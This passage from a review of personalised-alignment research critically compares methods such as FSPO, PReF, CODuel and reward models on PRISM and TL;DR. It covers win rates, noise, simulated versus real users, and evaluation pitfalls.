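The win rate rose from 65.7% with one example to 69.3% with two, 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight. The last gain is surprisingly large, since the previous two were about three points each. In a separate test of the amount of training data, the win rate was 70.1% with a tenth of the data and 69.5% with a quarter, which gives some idea of the noise. Noise of that size can't explain a gain of ten points. But the eight-example model was also the main model in the study, and may have received more tuning than the others.

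The last two rows of the table don't establish Singh and colleagues' conclusion that the inferred description effectively recovers the true persona. The original model received the true persona, while a trained model received the inferred description, and training on everyone's choices added 22 points even without a persona. A trained model given the true persona might well have exceeded 90.9%. A high win rate also doesn't require an accurate description. FSPO described the travel blogger as "nature-loving" in this same task.

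### Why refined personas are easy to learn

Singh and colleagues added details to vague personas one comparison at a time. One persona was a 22-year-old woman from Asia who enjoyed local festivals. For a question about starting a career in digital marketing, she had to choose between a response that suggested freelancing for small organisations and one that suggested building her own website. Her description didn't indicate which she would prefer, so GPT-4o picked a response at random and added to the description that she "prefers hands-on experiences and connecting with local communities". The next comparison used the longer description. After the last one, a model relabelled all her comparisons using the finished description.

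Singh and colleagues argue that the random choice gives personas tastes that a language model wouldn't have guessed from their age, region and gender. But it also replaces every undecided answer with a firm preference, worded broadly enough to determine many of the persona's other choices. A real person may like to learn cooking by doing it and marketing from a textbook, but a method that infers "hands-on" from a few of a simulated user's choices can apply it to almost all the others and will usually be right.

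Refining the personas made the task easier by reducing the entropy of the simulated choices from 0.92 to 0.19 bits. Eight answers could therefore provide at most 0.6 bits of information about the original personas and 6.5 bits about the refined ones. For people who pick the response they favour 80% of the time, which is one reading of the three-day retest, the limit is 2.2 bits.

If comparisons test only one taste, such as brevity, and a user picks the response they prefer 97% of the time, the majority of three answers identifies the taste correctly 99.7% of the time. If the user does so only 80% of the time, three answers identify it correctly 89.6% of the time, and it takes 17 answers to reach 99.7%. No model can then predict the user's choices with more than 80% accuracy. Discarding pairs whose verdict depended on the order of the responses made the simulated task even easier, since these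 were probably the closest decisions.

### How PReF improves with more answers

For the Attributes dataset, Shenfeld and colleagues defined seven attributes with two opposite settings each, such as verbose or concise, and polite or rude. Each user prefers a particular setting for each of two attributes, which gives 84 users, one for each combination. GPT-4o wrote pairs of contrasting responses to 100 prompts and judged every pair as each of the 84 users. Shenfeld and colleagues kept a fifth of the users and a fifth of the pairs for testing.

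| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

Shenfeld and colleagues call these figures win rates in one place and AUC in another. AUC measures how well a model separates the comparisons in which the user chose the first response from those in which they chose the second. On either measure, 50% means the method achieved nothing. The margins of error are about two points, so PReF and VPL were level after five answers, and PReF was clearly ahead after 20. This fits how the methods work, since PReF's estimate becomes more precise as answers accumulate, whereas VPL's encoder has to learn in training how to use longer histories. PAL's low scores are harder to interpret because it trained for the same number of steps as the others but with a learning rate a hundred times smaller, so it may have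 needed longer.

With fewer than ten answers, PReF's AUC was 10 to 15 points above that of a single reward model trained on all users. This gap is unusually wide because 23 of the 84 simulated users (27%) want responses that are rude, unengaging, or both. A single reward model has no chance of satisfying them, but real people with these preferences are presumably rare. The simulated users also suit PReF's assumptions, because a small number of components with positive and negative weights can represent seven opposed attributes. With only about 17 test users, the results for another set of users could differ by more than the stated margins.

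Shenfeld and colleagues also had GPT-4o play PRISM participants, using profiles the participants had filled in. PReF won 76.7% of comparisons against non-personalised responses after five answers and 80.2% after ten. The language model won only 61.9% when it was instead given the instructions that each participant had written for an assistant. However, the simulated participants based their choices on the whole profile, including age, religion and education, and the instructions were only one part of it. PReF could learn from the answers whatever GPT-4o had inferred from the rest of the profile, so the result doesn't show that five answers tell an assistant more than a person's own instructions do.

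### Borrowing from similar users

PersonalLLM makes it possible to simulate a company with thousands of past users and a new one it hardly knows. Zollo and colleagues created 10,000 past users, each with 50 prompts and their favourite and least favourite answer to each prompt. They then tested 1,000 new users, who had made the same kind of choice on five random prompts. For each new user, the system worked in four steps:

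1. Represent every user by the average difference between the embeddings of their favourite and least favourite answers.
2. Find the 20 past users whose average difference points in the most similar direction.
3. Among their 1,000 recorded choices, find the three whose prompts most resemble the new request.
4. Put the favourite answers from these three choices in the prompt of a language model, which then answers the request.

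Using examples from similar past users worked slightly better than using the new user's own five choices. Part of the gain may have come from finding examples on the right topic, because the user's own choices were on random topics. But embeddings based on both the favourite and rejected answers worked better than those based on either alone, which suggests that finding the right users also helped. The conditions were favourable, because with α at 0.05, roughly a thousand past users follow each of the ten reward models, so there were many similar users to find.

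In a second experiment, the new users had already made choices on prompts similar to the request. Showing the model only their favourite answers worked better than also showing the rejected ones, even though the rejected answers add information about the user's taste. Even showing the user's least favourite answers, falsely labelled as favourites, worked better than showing no examples. Zollo and colleagues explain that all the answers came from stronger models than the one under test, so it could improve by imitating them. Improving on a model that sees no examples is therefore poor evidence that the model has learned anything about the user.

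### Eight methods on three datasets

These studies differ in their users, models and measures, so their results are hard to compare. Dong and colleagues tested eight methods on the same three datasets, mostly with Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. Two datasets are synthetic. One has eight users based on PersonalLLM's reward models, and the other is P-SOUPS, whose personas have opposing preferences. The third contains five human annotators' choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows accuracy on held-out comparisons with the largest training sets.

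| Method | PersonalLLM | P-SOUPS | Reddit summaries (human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 62% | 51% | 65% |
| One reward model for everyone | 74% | 49% | 64% |
| One reward model that sees the user's ID | 72% | 50% | 61% |
| Three similar past choices in the prompt | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| VPL | 74% | 62% | 64% |
| GPO | 81% | 51% | 59% |
| A separate reward model for each user | 86% | 80% | 62% |
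| A learned embedding for each user | 88% | 86% | 68% |

The last method learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each user, and trains the reward model on every comparison both with that embedding and with a generic one. It did best on all three datasets. On P-SOUPS, where users strongly disagreed, Dong and colleagues report gaps of up to 36 percentage points between methods, such as the gap between learned embeddings and user IDs. But the ranking depends on the amount of data. With only 1,000 training comparisons from P-SOUPS, separate reward models reached 74% and learned embeddings 55%.

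Personalisation can improve predictions much less on the human data, where the best method scored four points higher than a single reward model shared by all annotators. Each annotator agrees with the majority on 81% to 87% of comparisons, but the shared model predicted only 64% of choices correctly. Most of its errors therefore came from failing to predict what the annotators agreed on. On this dataset, a better model of what makes a good summary would help more than personalisation.

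Accuracy for individual users can also differ greatly from the average. One PersonalLLM user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The shared reward model correctly predicted 35% of this user's choices, learned embeddings 57%, separate reward models 71% and GPO 81%. But GPO's accuracy was below 50% for two other users. VPL's accuracy matched the shared reward model's for all eight users, to the nearest percentage point. This could be because VPL's decoder ignored the hidden variable, or because of an error in copying the results.

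For new users, Dong and colleagues tested adaptation with 30, 100 and 300 comparisons on PersonalLLM:

| Method | 30 comparisons | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model, no adaptation | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Reward model of the most similar training user | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Shared reward model, trained further on the new user | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| GPO | 83% | 85% | 85% |

A separate reward model trained on the new user's full data reached 85%, so GPO came close with 30 comparisons. GPO's result is the study's best for few-shot adaptation, but it may not hold elsewhere. The test of new users did not include P-SOUPS, where GPO was no better than guessing even for users it had trained on, or the human summaries, where it did worse than the shared reward model. The baseline in the test was also weak, because the shared reward model was trained further for a single pass through the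 new user's comparisons and became slightly worse.

Dong and colleagues also measured a "personalization tax", the loss of general abilities when a reward model adapts to individuals. They used RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the agreed better of two responses higher, such as a refusal of a dangerous request. They report losses of up to 20% on safety and reasoning. On P-SOUPS, separate reward models for each user lowered the safety score from 92% to 82% and the reasoning score from 84% to 77%. Training one reward model on everybody's P-SOUPS data lowered them further, to 70% and 58%. Since the non-personalised model lost more, personalisation can't be the main cause. A more likely cause is that the personas' opposite preferences give the shared model contradictory labels. On the human summaries, separate reward models lowered neither score.

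### Where simulated users differ from people

Simulations are useful for rejecting methods, because a method that can't infer a simulated user's clear and steady taste is unlikely to succeed with people. Success in simulation is weaker evidence. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants to compare four models and had GPT-4o play each participant in the same experiment. The simulated users ranked the models in roughly the same order as the people did. On individual judgments, however, they matched the people they were playing far less well than those people matched themselves. They were also more alike than the real participants, raised different topics and were more influenced by a response's position on the screen. A simulation of this kind may show which model most people prefer, but not whether a method has correctly inferred a particular person's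 preferences.

A newer simulator might do better than GPT-4o, which was already two years old, but *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a large gap between real users and 24 simulators based on language models in coding and writing tasks. Simulated users can also be too helpful. In the customer-service tests of *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), AI agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who volunteered the relevant facts and never really lost patience. Those tests didn't involve inferring preferences, but a simulated user who made their tastes unusually clear would make that easier too.

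Another problem arises when the simulator, the judge and the trained model share biases. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o wrote many of the questions, refined the personas and judged the responses. Suppose GPT-4o associates retired farmers with short, practical answers, so that simulated farmers choose them 95% of the time, when only 60% of real retired farmers would. The trained model learns to give such answers to anyone who seems to be a retired farmer, and the judge rates them highly because the description includes "retired farmer". The other 40% of real retired farmers would get the wrong kind of answer, and the simulation would not reveal it. A different judge might detect one model's quirks, but not a stereotype that both judges learned from similar text.

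PersonalLLM avoids a judge of this kind by using each simulated user's own weighted score to determine which response is better. That score combines the scores of ten reward models, so it still includes any bias they share toward a certain style. Because each user is exactly a weighted sum of ten functions, the central assumption of factor models holds by construction. It may not hold for real people. Eldagla and colleagues' factor model recovered the preferences they had planted in synthetic data, but they found no reliable benefit from personal weights on real people's choices. Researchers can make simulated users less consistent by adding random errors, but they would still have to guess which tastes people have and how those tastes vary across topics.

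## Tests on preference combinations absent from training

Researchers who simulate users can leave chosen profiles out of training and test whether a method still serves them well. Few benchmarks are set up for this. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) lists the lack of protocols for testing generalisation across users as a critical problem of current benchmarks. Some datasets split the questions between training and testing but keep the same users in both. The dataset built for *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) has 50 personas, each with 100 comparisons for training and 100 for testing. A good score on that split would show only that a method can answer new questions from users it was trained on.

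### Sentiment and length in reviews

Besides the education and general-question tasks, Singh and colleagues tested FSPO on writing reviews of films, series and books. Users differ in sentiment (positive or negative) and in length (concise or verbose). The results cover "trained" and "interpolated" users, and in both cases the titles to review are new.

The interpolated users want two traits at once, such as a review that is concise and negative, and Singh and colleagues say that these users do not occur in the preference data. The trained users apparently cared about one trait each, since the paper presents the two traits as separate axes and treats pairs as an extra test. If so, training covered four users (positive, negative, concise and verbose) and the test covered the four possible pairs, which is about the smallest possible test of new combinations of known traits. As preference vectors,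 the trained users would include (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a user who wants both traits would be (0.5, 0.5), halfway between them.

The table again shows win rates against the original Llama model.

| Method | Examples | Trained users | Interpolated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with the user's choices in the prompt | 4 | 66.6% | 61.9% |
| Model trained to imitate preferred responses | 4 | 66.5% | 66.1% |
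| FSPO | 4 | 78.4% | 71.3% |
| Original model with the user's choices in the prompt | 8 | 69.1% | 59.1% |
| Model trained to imitate preferred responses | 8 | 65.6% | 70.7% |
| FSPO | 8 | 80.4% | 73.6% |
| FSPO with an inferred description | 8 | 92.3% | 84.6% |

FSPO loses about seven points on interpolated users, with or without the description. The original model, which had trained on neither group, lost ten points with eight examples. Interpolated users are probably harder to please whether or not the combination is new, because a response has to get two things right. The imitation-trained model, however, did five points better on them. So FSPO can combine two familiar traits, but these results don't show how much of its loss comes from the combination being new.

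Some failures also don't show up in the win rate. Asked to review *The Dark Knight* for a user who likes long negative reviews, FSPO wrote a scathing review of the sequel, *The Dark Knight Rises*. For the user who likes short negative reviews, it called the film "a thrilling ride" before criticising the plot. Either review could still win if the original model's review suited the user even less.

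### TutorDuel: six teaching styles and 350 students

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) introduces TutorDuel, a benchmark with far more profiles, in which the system starts with no preference data. A simulated student asks 24 mathematics questions and does not return. For each question, the system picks two of six teaching styles and shows an answer in each, and the student chooses one. The styles are a rigorous prover, a worked-examples tutor, a Socratic guide who mostly asks questions, a tutor who uses analogies, a concise cheat sheet and a patient step-by-step coach. The best style depends on the question as well as the student, since the same student may want an analogy for a definition and numbered steps for a calculation.

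The system has to serve students well while it is still learning about them, so every answer it shows counts. Each style has a utility U on each question, and the student's favourite has a utility of 1. Showing styles a and b costs

regret = 2 − U(a) − U(b).

The two styles shown must differ, so even a perfect system has to show the second-best style next to the best one. Excess regret leaves out the regret from showing the second-best style. Suppose the best style has a utility of 1, the second-best 0.9 and another 0.6. Showing the best style and the 0.6 style gives a regret of 0.4, of which 0.1 was unavoidable, so the excess regret is 0.3. A method's score is the percentage of random selection's excess regret that it removes. Random selection scores 0, and a method would have to show the best two styles on every question to score 100.

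Puech and colleagues designed their method, CODuel, on eight hand-written profiles and then tested it on three groups of 350 new students, with new topics. CODuel starts from scratch with each group, so students are new only relative to earlier students in the same group.

The first group has eight new hand-written profiles, such as an olympiad competitor and an engineer with a deadline. About 44 students share each profile, so after the early arrivals, nearly every new student has a profile that has already appeared.

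The second group, called Composite, tests new combinations of preferences. Its profiles vary in seven traits, including preferred length, tone and what the student wants from a definition. These traits allow 3,072 combinations, and no two students have the same one. Every setting of every trait appears in dozens of students' profiles, so by the end of the run each new profile combines settings that have appeared before.

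The third group, Quirky, adds two of ten personal quirks to each student. Each quirk recurs in about 70 students, so this group doesn't really test new traits. More importantly, the system can only choose among six fixed styles, so it cannot accommodate a student who wants British spelling, and a dislike of numbered lists mostly makes the step-by-step coach a worse match.

### How CODuel learns from earlier students

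CODuel describes each student by seven weights. Six of them say how much the student likes each style in general. The seventh multiplies a score from a separate language model, which reads the question and estimates how badly each style would serve it. A style's estimated utility is the student's weight for that style plus the seventh weight times this score. CODuel recalibrates the scores as it sees which styles students actually choose. For each student it works as follows:

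1. Start from a prior learned from earlier students. The prior is a mixture of normal distributions, each describing one recurring pattern of weights, plus a broad distribution for students unlike anyone so far. After n students, the broad part keeps a share of at least 20/(20 + n), which is half after 20 students and about 5% by the last one.
2. After each choice, update the estimated weights within every part of the mixture, and give a larger share to the parts that predicted the student's choices well.
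3. For each possible pair of styles, add the expected regret now to the expected regret over the rest of the session, given what the student's choice would reveal. Show the pair with the lowest total.
4. When the student leaves, refit the mixture to all the completed sessions.

A second learner, which ignores earlier students, runs alongside the mixture and picks the styles for at least the first eight students. After that, the mixture picks them only while it has predicted past choices better than the second learner, by more than half a standard error on average.

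Because the prior has several centres, it avoids shrinking everyone towards one average person. Puech and colleagues tested whether this matters by replacing the mixture with a single normal distribution whose spread CODuel also learns. Excess regret rose by 7.0% with the eight profiles but fell by about 2% in the other two groups. Several centres evidently help when students come in a few distinct types, but not when each has their own combination of traits. Learning the spread mattered more, since a single narrow distribution, which treats everyone as nearly the same, raised excess regret by 9% to 30%.

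### Results on new students

| Method | Eight new profiles | 350 new combinations | With quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Library of the eight old profiles | 23 | 32 | 33 |
| CODuel's second learner, each student from scratch | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| Best competing method | 33 | 38 | 38 |
| CODuel | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Best fixed pair for each student, chosen in hindsight | 76 | 66 | 68 |
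| Per-student oracle | 85 | 81 | 82 |

The oracle uses the same seven weights as CODuel but chooses them in hindsight to minimise each student's regret. CODuel reaches 54% to 57% of the oracle's score. This comparison is demanding because the oracle starts with weights fitted to the student and is scored on the same 24 questions used to fit them.

Learning from earlier students accounts for much of CODuel's advantage. In the first quarter of arrivals, CODuel's excess regret per student was 14% to 16% lower than the second learner's, and in the last quarter it was 27% to 31% lower. The second learner did not improve over the run because it retains nothing about students who leave.

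The library in the second row provides the most direct evidence on unfamiliar profiles. It records how students with each of the eight old profiles choose, and uses the current student's choices to infer which profile they have. On new topics it scored 54 for students with the old profiles, the same as CODuel. On new students its score fell to between 23 and 33, and with the eight new profiles it did worse than learning each student from scratch. Modeling some profiles very well therefore helps little with others, and can do harm if the system has to assign every new student one of the known profiles. The broad part of CODuel's prior is meant to prevent this.

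Two competing methods that learn a population average also did poorly on the eight new profiles, scoring 23 each. These profiles differ from one another more than the old ones do. On the 350 combinations, both methods did better than learning from scratch.

CODuel's scores also varied widely between students, which its averages don't show. It scored 61 for a history graduate who wants to be asked questions and for whom the Socratic guide is the best style 97% of the time. It scored only 29 for a student retaking a failed course, who wants to be told exactly what to write and why it is right.

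### Checks on the simulated students

GPT-6 Luna, a language model, simulates the students. To check the simulation, two of the three authors read 204 comparisons with the student's profile and judged which answer that student would prefer. They agreed with each other on 69.6% of comparisons, and the model's choices matched one author's on 74.0% and the other's on 73.0%. The model's average is 3.9 points above the authors' agreement with each other, but the 95% interval for this difference runs from −2.5 to +10.0. On the 142 comparisons where the authors agreed, the model chose the same answer 119 times.

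This shows that the model reads a profile about as well as a careful person does. It doesn't show that real students choose this way, since the authors were guessing what invented students would choose, and one author had written the profiles. When Puech and colleagues repeated the experiments with a different model as the judge, CODuel again came first in all three groups, with scores of 59, 55 and 53.

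The students' choices are at least realistically noisy. When the model chooses twice between the same two answers for the same student, its choices match about 70% of the time. People repeated 68% of their choices in the three-day retest of *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, while FSPO's refined personas imply a rate of about 94%. TutorDuel's lower scores may therefore better indicate what a method could achieve with people, although the similar rates could have quite different causes.

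If CODuel's gains come from similarities between students, they should disappear when those similarities are removed. In the first of two tests of this, Puech and colleagues shuffled the six style labels separately for each student used in development. A student who had consistently preferred proofs might now prefer cheat sheets just as consistently, so each student's preferences could still be learned individually, but one student's choices no longer helped predict another's. As expected, CODuel's excess regret stayed within 1% of the second learner's.

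The other control used numerical users with randomly drawn weights and no shared pattern. CODuel again did about as well as learning each user from scratch. When Puech and colleagues removed the rule for when the mixture may take over, excess regret was 13% higher than with learning from scratch. For the competing methods that share information between users, it was between 48% and 207% higher. The rule made little difference with the simulated students, so it mainly protects against populations in which earlier users are misleading.

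### Acting on a stated profile

CODuel has to infer each student's preferences. Other methods receive the preference profile as weights or a description, and have to follow profiles that were absent from their training.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, combine separately trained models. Their users are the eight P-SOUPS personas. Jang and colleagues train six versions of a 7-billion-parameter language model, one for each setting of the three traits. To serve a user, they average the parameters of the three versions that match the profile. If θ₀ stands for the original parameters and Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ for the changes that training made in the three versions, an equal average gives

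θ₀ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃)/3.

This kind of merging resembles a factor model, except that the weights apply to a language model's parameters rather than to reward scores. Applying a third of a parameter change does not necessarily produce a third of the change in behaviour, so testing is the only way to know whether the merged model has all three traits.

No merged combination occurs in training, so this tests new combinations of known traits. The main alternative is a single model trained on all eight combinations, with the desired traits written in the prompt. Merging scales better to many traits. With ten traits of two settings each, merging would need 20 models, while the single model would have to cover 1,024 combinations.

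The merged models won 53.0% of contests against the rival when GPT-4 was the judge, but only 43.8% with human raters. The GPT-4 figure comes from at most 400 contests and has a margin of error of about five points, so it is consistent with a draw. The human evaluation was even smaller. Neither result settles whether training on the actual combinations helps.

The scoring is also lenient. Judges compare the two responses on each trait separately, and a response wins if it is better on more traits than it is worse on. A merged model can therefore win with a simpler, shorter response that isn't friendly, even though a user with that profile wants all three traits. The raters also judged against an assigned profile, so their verdicts don't measure their own preferences.

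Rewards-in-Context, a method from 2024, uses one model and puts the desired scores in its prompt. The model is trained on responses labelled with their scores from several reward models. A developer can then request, for example, a high score on helpfulness and a moderate one on humour. A new combination of scores needs no further training, but the model may not be able to produce scores that rarely occurred together in the data. In Singh and colleagues' test on general questions, the method won 53.3% of contests against the original model, compared with 82.6% for FSPO. This is weak evidence about unseen combinations, because Rewards-in-Context is designed for a few named rewards and the 1,500 personas in that test differ in ways that no short list covers.

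Janus, another model from 2024, takes the profile as a written system message, the instructions a developer puts before a conversation. It was trained on many messages describing different mixtures of values and tested on messages absent from the training data. It is hard to judge how new a free-text profile is, because an unseen message may only reword or recombine familiar values, or it may name a value that was absent from this training but that the model had already learned from web text.

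*From 1,000,000 Users to Every User* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) takes a more systematic approach, called AlignX. It defines a large space of preferences and builds a dataset of more than 1.3 million personalised examples. According to *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, the space has 90 dimensions covering basic human needs, universal values and common interests, and an AI labelled the preferences. Li and colleagues train models in two ways. One conditions the model directly on information about the user. The other first estimates the user's preferences as a distribution and then aligns the response to that estimate, which a researcher could check.

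Li and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 17.06% over existing methods on four benchmarks, and a strong ability to adapt to novel preferences. The second claim depends on what counts as novel. Even with only two settings per dimension, 90 dimensions would allow about 10²⁷ profiles, so almost any user's profile would be a new combination. A preference outside all 90 dimensions would be a much harder test, and success on new combinations does not imply success there.

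### Failing to infer and failing to act

When a response doesn't suit a user, the system may have inferred the wrong preferences, or it may have inferred the right ones and failed to follow them. Giving the system the user's true profile helps distinguish these cases, because it no longer has to infer the preferences. If the response is still bad, the fault is in how the system generates a response from the profile.

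TutorDuel allows a rough version of this comparison. On the 350 new combinations, CODuel scores 44 and the oracle 81. Most of the 37-point gap comes from having too little information about the student early in the session or from estimating the student's preferences wrongly, but hindsight also inflates the oracle's score. No system that describes a student with these seven weights can gain the remaining 19 points, from 81 to 100. Some reflect preferences that the weights can't express, and some are noise, since the simulated students' choices depend partly on which answer comes first.

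In FSPO's review task, a user's eight choices probably gave enough evidence to identify the kind of user. There are at most eight kinds (four with one trait and four with two), so identifying the right one takes at most three bits, and the simulated users chose quite consistently. Yet with the same eight choices, having the model write a description of the user first raised the win rate for interpolated users from 73.6% to 84.6%. The description contains no information about the user that wasn't in the choices, so without it FSPO must have been using the choices poorly. The comparison can't show whether the extra step improved the inference or the writing, and part of the gain may come from the additional training on true descriptions.

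A model may not follow a preference profile stated in its prompt. When Jang and colleagues prompted the original model with the three desired traits, GPT-4 preferred the merged models' responses 55% of the time, and human raters preferred them 62.5% of the time. The original model was a small one from 2023, and current models follow such instructions much better.

More recent models still have difficulty extending a preference to a new situation. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tests this with preferences that users mention while describing an experience. For instance, a user might complain that a restaurant was too noisy and later ask for a hotel. The complaint suggests that they want a quiet hotel, though they never said so. Models did worse on these extended preferences than on the original ones.

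Many models did better when reminded to take the user's preferences into account. With the reminder, the Qwen3 models, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did better on the extended preferences than they had on the original ones without it. The reminder adds no information about the user, so these models could often work out the preference but didn't do so without being reminded. A benchmark that records only the final response would count this as a failure to generalise, although adding one instruction can largely fix it.

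### Traits outside the training range

None of these experiments clearly tests a trait absent from training. FSPO's interpolated users combine traits it had trained on, and TutorDuel's quirks recur throughout the run. Jang and colleagues did add two new styles, sassy and sarcastic, but they first trained a new model for each. The merged models then won 59% of contests against a rival retrained on all 16 combinations. This shows that merging can add a style without retraining on every combination, but not that it works for a style no model was trained on. They also call helpfulness an "unseen objective", but they used it to check whether personalisation had damaged the general quality of responses, not to represent a user with a new taste.

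A factor model with frozen components can't express a trait that was absent from training. A language model that reads the user's choices isn't so strictly limited, because it has already learned concepts such as sarcasm and brevity. The original Llama model's results in the review task give some idea of how much this helps. It was not trained on any of these users, so it had no personalisation training on any of the traits. Given eight examples, it won 69.1% of contests for users with one trait and 59.1% for users with two. This was clearly better than no personalisation but well behind FSPO, and the model may simply have copied the sentiment and length of the preferred examples.

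The review task could provide a direct test with little extra work. A researcher could train a model with FSPO only on users who care about sentiment, then test it on users who care about length. If it still beat the original model given the same examples, it would have learned something general about inferring preferences from users' choices. If it did worse, its training would have taught it to look for sentiment and overlook other preferences.

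## Tests on the recorded choices of real people

Accuracy on held-out choices recorded from real people doesn't depend on a simulator's assumptions. However, researchers can't ask these people new questions, so a method has to learn from their choices among the responses they were shown. Most studies of this kind use one of three datasets.

PRISM contains 8,011 live conversations that 1,500 participants in 75 countries had with 21 language models. Participants judged the replies in their own conversations, which were often about value-laden subjects. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) extracted about 22 comparisons per person for their training group. Bose and colleagues report fewer than four examples per person to learn from, apparently because they count conversations rather than comparisons.

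Community Alignment has 15,000 participants in five countries, and some of them contributed far more than others. Eldagla and colleagues kept the English data from people with at least 50 usable comparisons and sampled 200 of them. The median number of comparisons per person in this sample was 225, which is about ten times as much evidence per person as in PRISM.

In the Reddit TL;DR dataset, workers compared two summaries of the same Reddit post. Only 40 workers made 50 or more comparisons, but those 40 made about 4,000 each. Researchers usually simulate having little data about a user by giving a method only 50 of a new worker's comparisons.

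### A small gain over the non-personalised baseline

Cai and colleagues tested Meta Reward Modeling against six other personalised methods on PRISM and TL;DR. They used half of the people to train the shared part of each model and treated the other half as new users. Each new user's comparisons were also split in half, one part for adaptation and the other for testing. For TL;DR, they limited adaptation to 50 comparisons. They repeated everything with 20 random splits and averaged the accuracy on new users:

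| Method | PRISM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model, no further training | 59.5% | 62.6% |
| Non-personalised baseline | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| PAL | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| SynthesizeMe | 63.4% | 66.3% |
| VPL | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| GPO | 64.2% | 68.0% |
| SynthesizeMe with fine-tuning | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9% | 69.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer pretrained model | 65.2% | 69.6% |

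The TL;DR results are for 100 comparisons from each training worker.

On PRISM, fitting one reward model to everybody's choices added 4.7 points to the pretrained model's accuracy. The best personalised method added another 0.7 points, and most of the others added nothing or did worse than the baseline. The last row can't be fairly compared with the baseline because it uses a newer pretrained model, which is more accurate even before training, by 0.6 points on PRISM and 1.9 on TL;DR. Cai and colleagues mark only the last row's gains as statistically significant and don't report a non-personalised baseline built on the newer model.

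A gain of 0.7 points across 20 splits is unlikely to be due to how users were divided between the halves. But it may not come from personalisation, because Meta Reward Modeling also learns better starting weights and components for everyone. Testing the starting weights on new users before any adaptation would separate the two effects, but Cai and colleagues don't report this test. They do report that accuracy rises steadily as a new user provides more examples, so adaptation probably contributes to the gain.

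Cai and colleagues also measured accuracy for the tenth of new users whose choices were predicted least accurately. Meta Reward Modeling predicted only 37.9% of these users' choices correctly, well below the accuracy of guessing, and the other methods did worse. The researchers attribute such low scores to unusual or inconsistent preferences. But they selected these users by their test scores, and when each user has few test comparisons, some will score badly by chance.

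Suppose the model had a 65% chance of predicting each choice correctly, whoever the user was, and each user had ten test comparisons. By luck alone, its accuracy would average about 37% for the worst tenth of users, 44% for the worst fifth and 53% for the worst half. The reported figures are 37.9%, 43.9% and 53.2%. Cai and colleagues don't give the number of test comparisons per user, but half of the 22 that Rezk and colleagues extracted would be 11, close to the ten assumed here. Luck could therefore explain nearly all of the apparent inequality. A fairer test would identify the badly served users with one set of comparisons and measure the model's accuracy for them on another.

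### A non-personalised model that beats the personalised ones

Rezk and colleagues also compared methods on PRISM, but they fine-tuned a language model with half a billion parameters, whereas most methods in the previous comparison used fixed embeddings from a model with eight billion. They trained on 1,232 participants and adapted to 139 new ones. Their main results use one test comparison per new user because another part of the study was expensive to run, but an appendix gives results for all the test comparisons.

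| Method | One comparison per user | All comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Non-personalised baseline | 77.9% | 64.5% |
| PReF | 74.3% | 62.7% |
| PAL | 70.7% | 62.5% |
| VPL | 68.4% | 60.3% |
| LoRe, weights and components updated in turn | 67.2% | 60.3% |
| LoRe, weights and components updated together | 66.0% | 56.5% |
| Second non-personalised model | 62.1% | 59.2% |
| Separate small network for each user | 52.8% | 49.7% |

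The non-personalised baseline has the highest accuracy in both columns. The second column is much more reliable, because the first covers only 139 comparisons and the baseline leads PReF there by only about five of them. The baseline's accuracy is 13 points lower in the second column. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop, so the 139 comparisons were probably easier than the rest.

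The better of the two non-personalised models scores a reply from its last token (a word or part of a word), while the other averages a score over all the tokens. This technical detail changes accuracy by 5.3 points on the full test set, about three times the gap between the better model and PReF. A researcher who used only the weaker model as a baseline could have reported that PReF improves accuracy by 3.5 points.

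These results may understate how well PReF works. Rezk and colleagues had to modify it to score single replies, and its initial decomposition works poorly on real PRISM data, where people didn't judge the same pairs.

They also tested whether accurate reward models would be useful for writing replies. They added each model's reward to a language model's log-probabilities, as one would to steer its choice of words, and checked whether the combined score was still higher for the reply the user had preferred. On the 139 comparisons, PReF's accuracy fell from 74% to 57–59%, depending on the size of the language model. VPL's fell only from 68% to 64–66%, level with the non-personalised baseline. A lead of a few points in held-out accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a method would produce better replies.

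### Why results on PRISM differ between papers

LoRe's results for new PRISM users vary widely:

| Study | LoRe | Non-personalised baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | 71.0% | 61.0% | +10.0 |
| Cai and colleagues | 63.1% | 64.2% | −1.1 |
| Rezk and colleagues, updated in turn | 60.3% | 64.5% | −4.2 |
| Rezk and colleagues, updated together | 56.5% | 64.5% | −8.0 |

Some of this variation comes from how the studies set up their tests. Bose and colleagues drop participants with fewer than six conversations, as do Cai and colleagues, while Eldagla and colleagues use PRISM's published split without a minimum. Studies also start from different language models and extract different numbers of comparisons from each conversation. Results can vary within a study too. Eldagla and colleagues' method scores about 67% on Community Alignment in one set of runs and 70.5% in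 a separate fit. Differences in setup tend to raise or lower every method's accuracy together, so a method's difference from a baseline in the same study is more informative than its accuracy alone. But they don't easily explain how LoRe's ten-point lead became a deficit.

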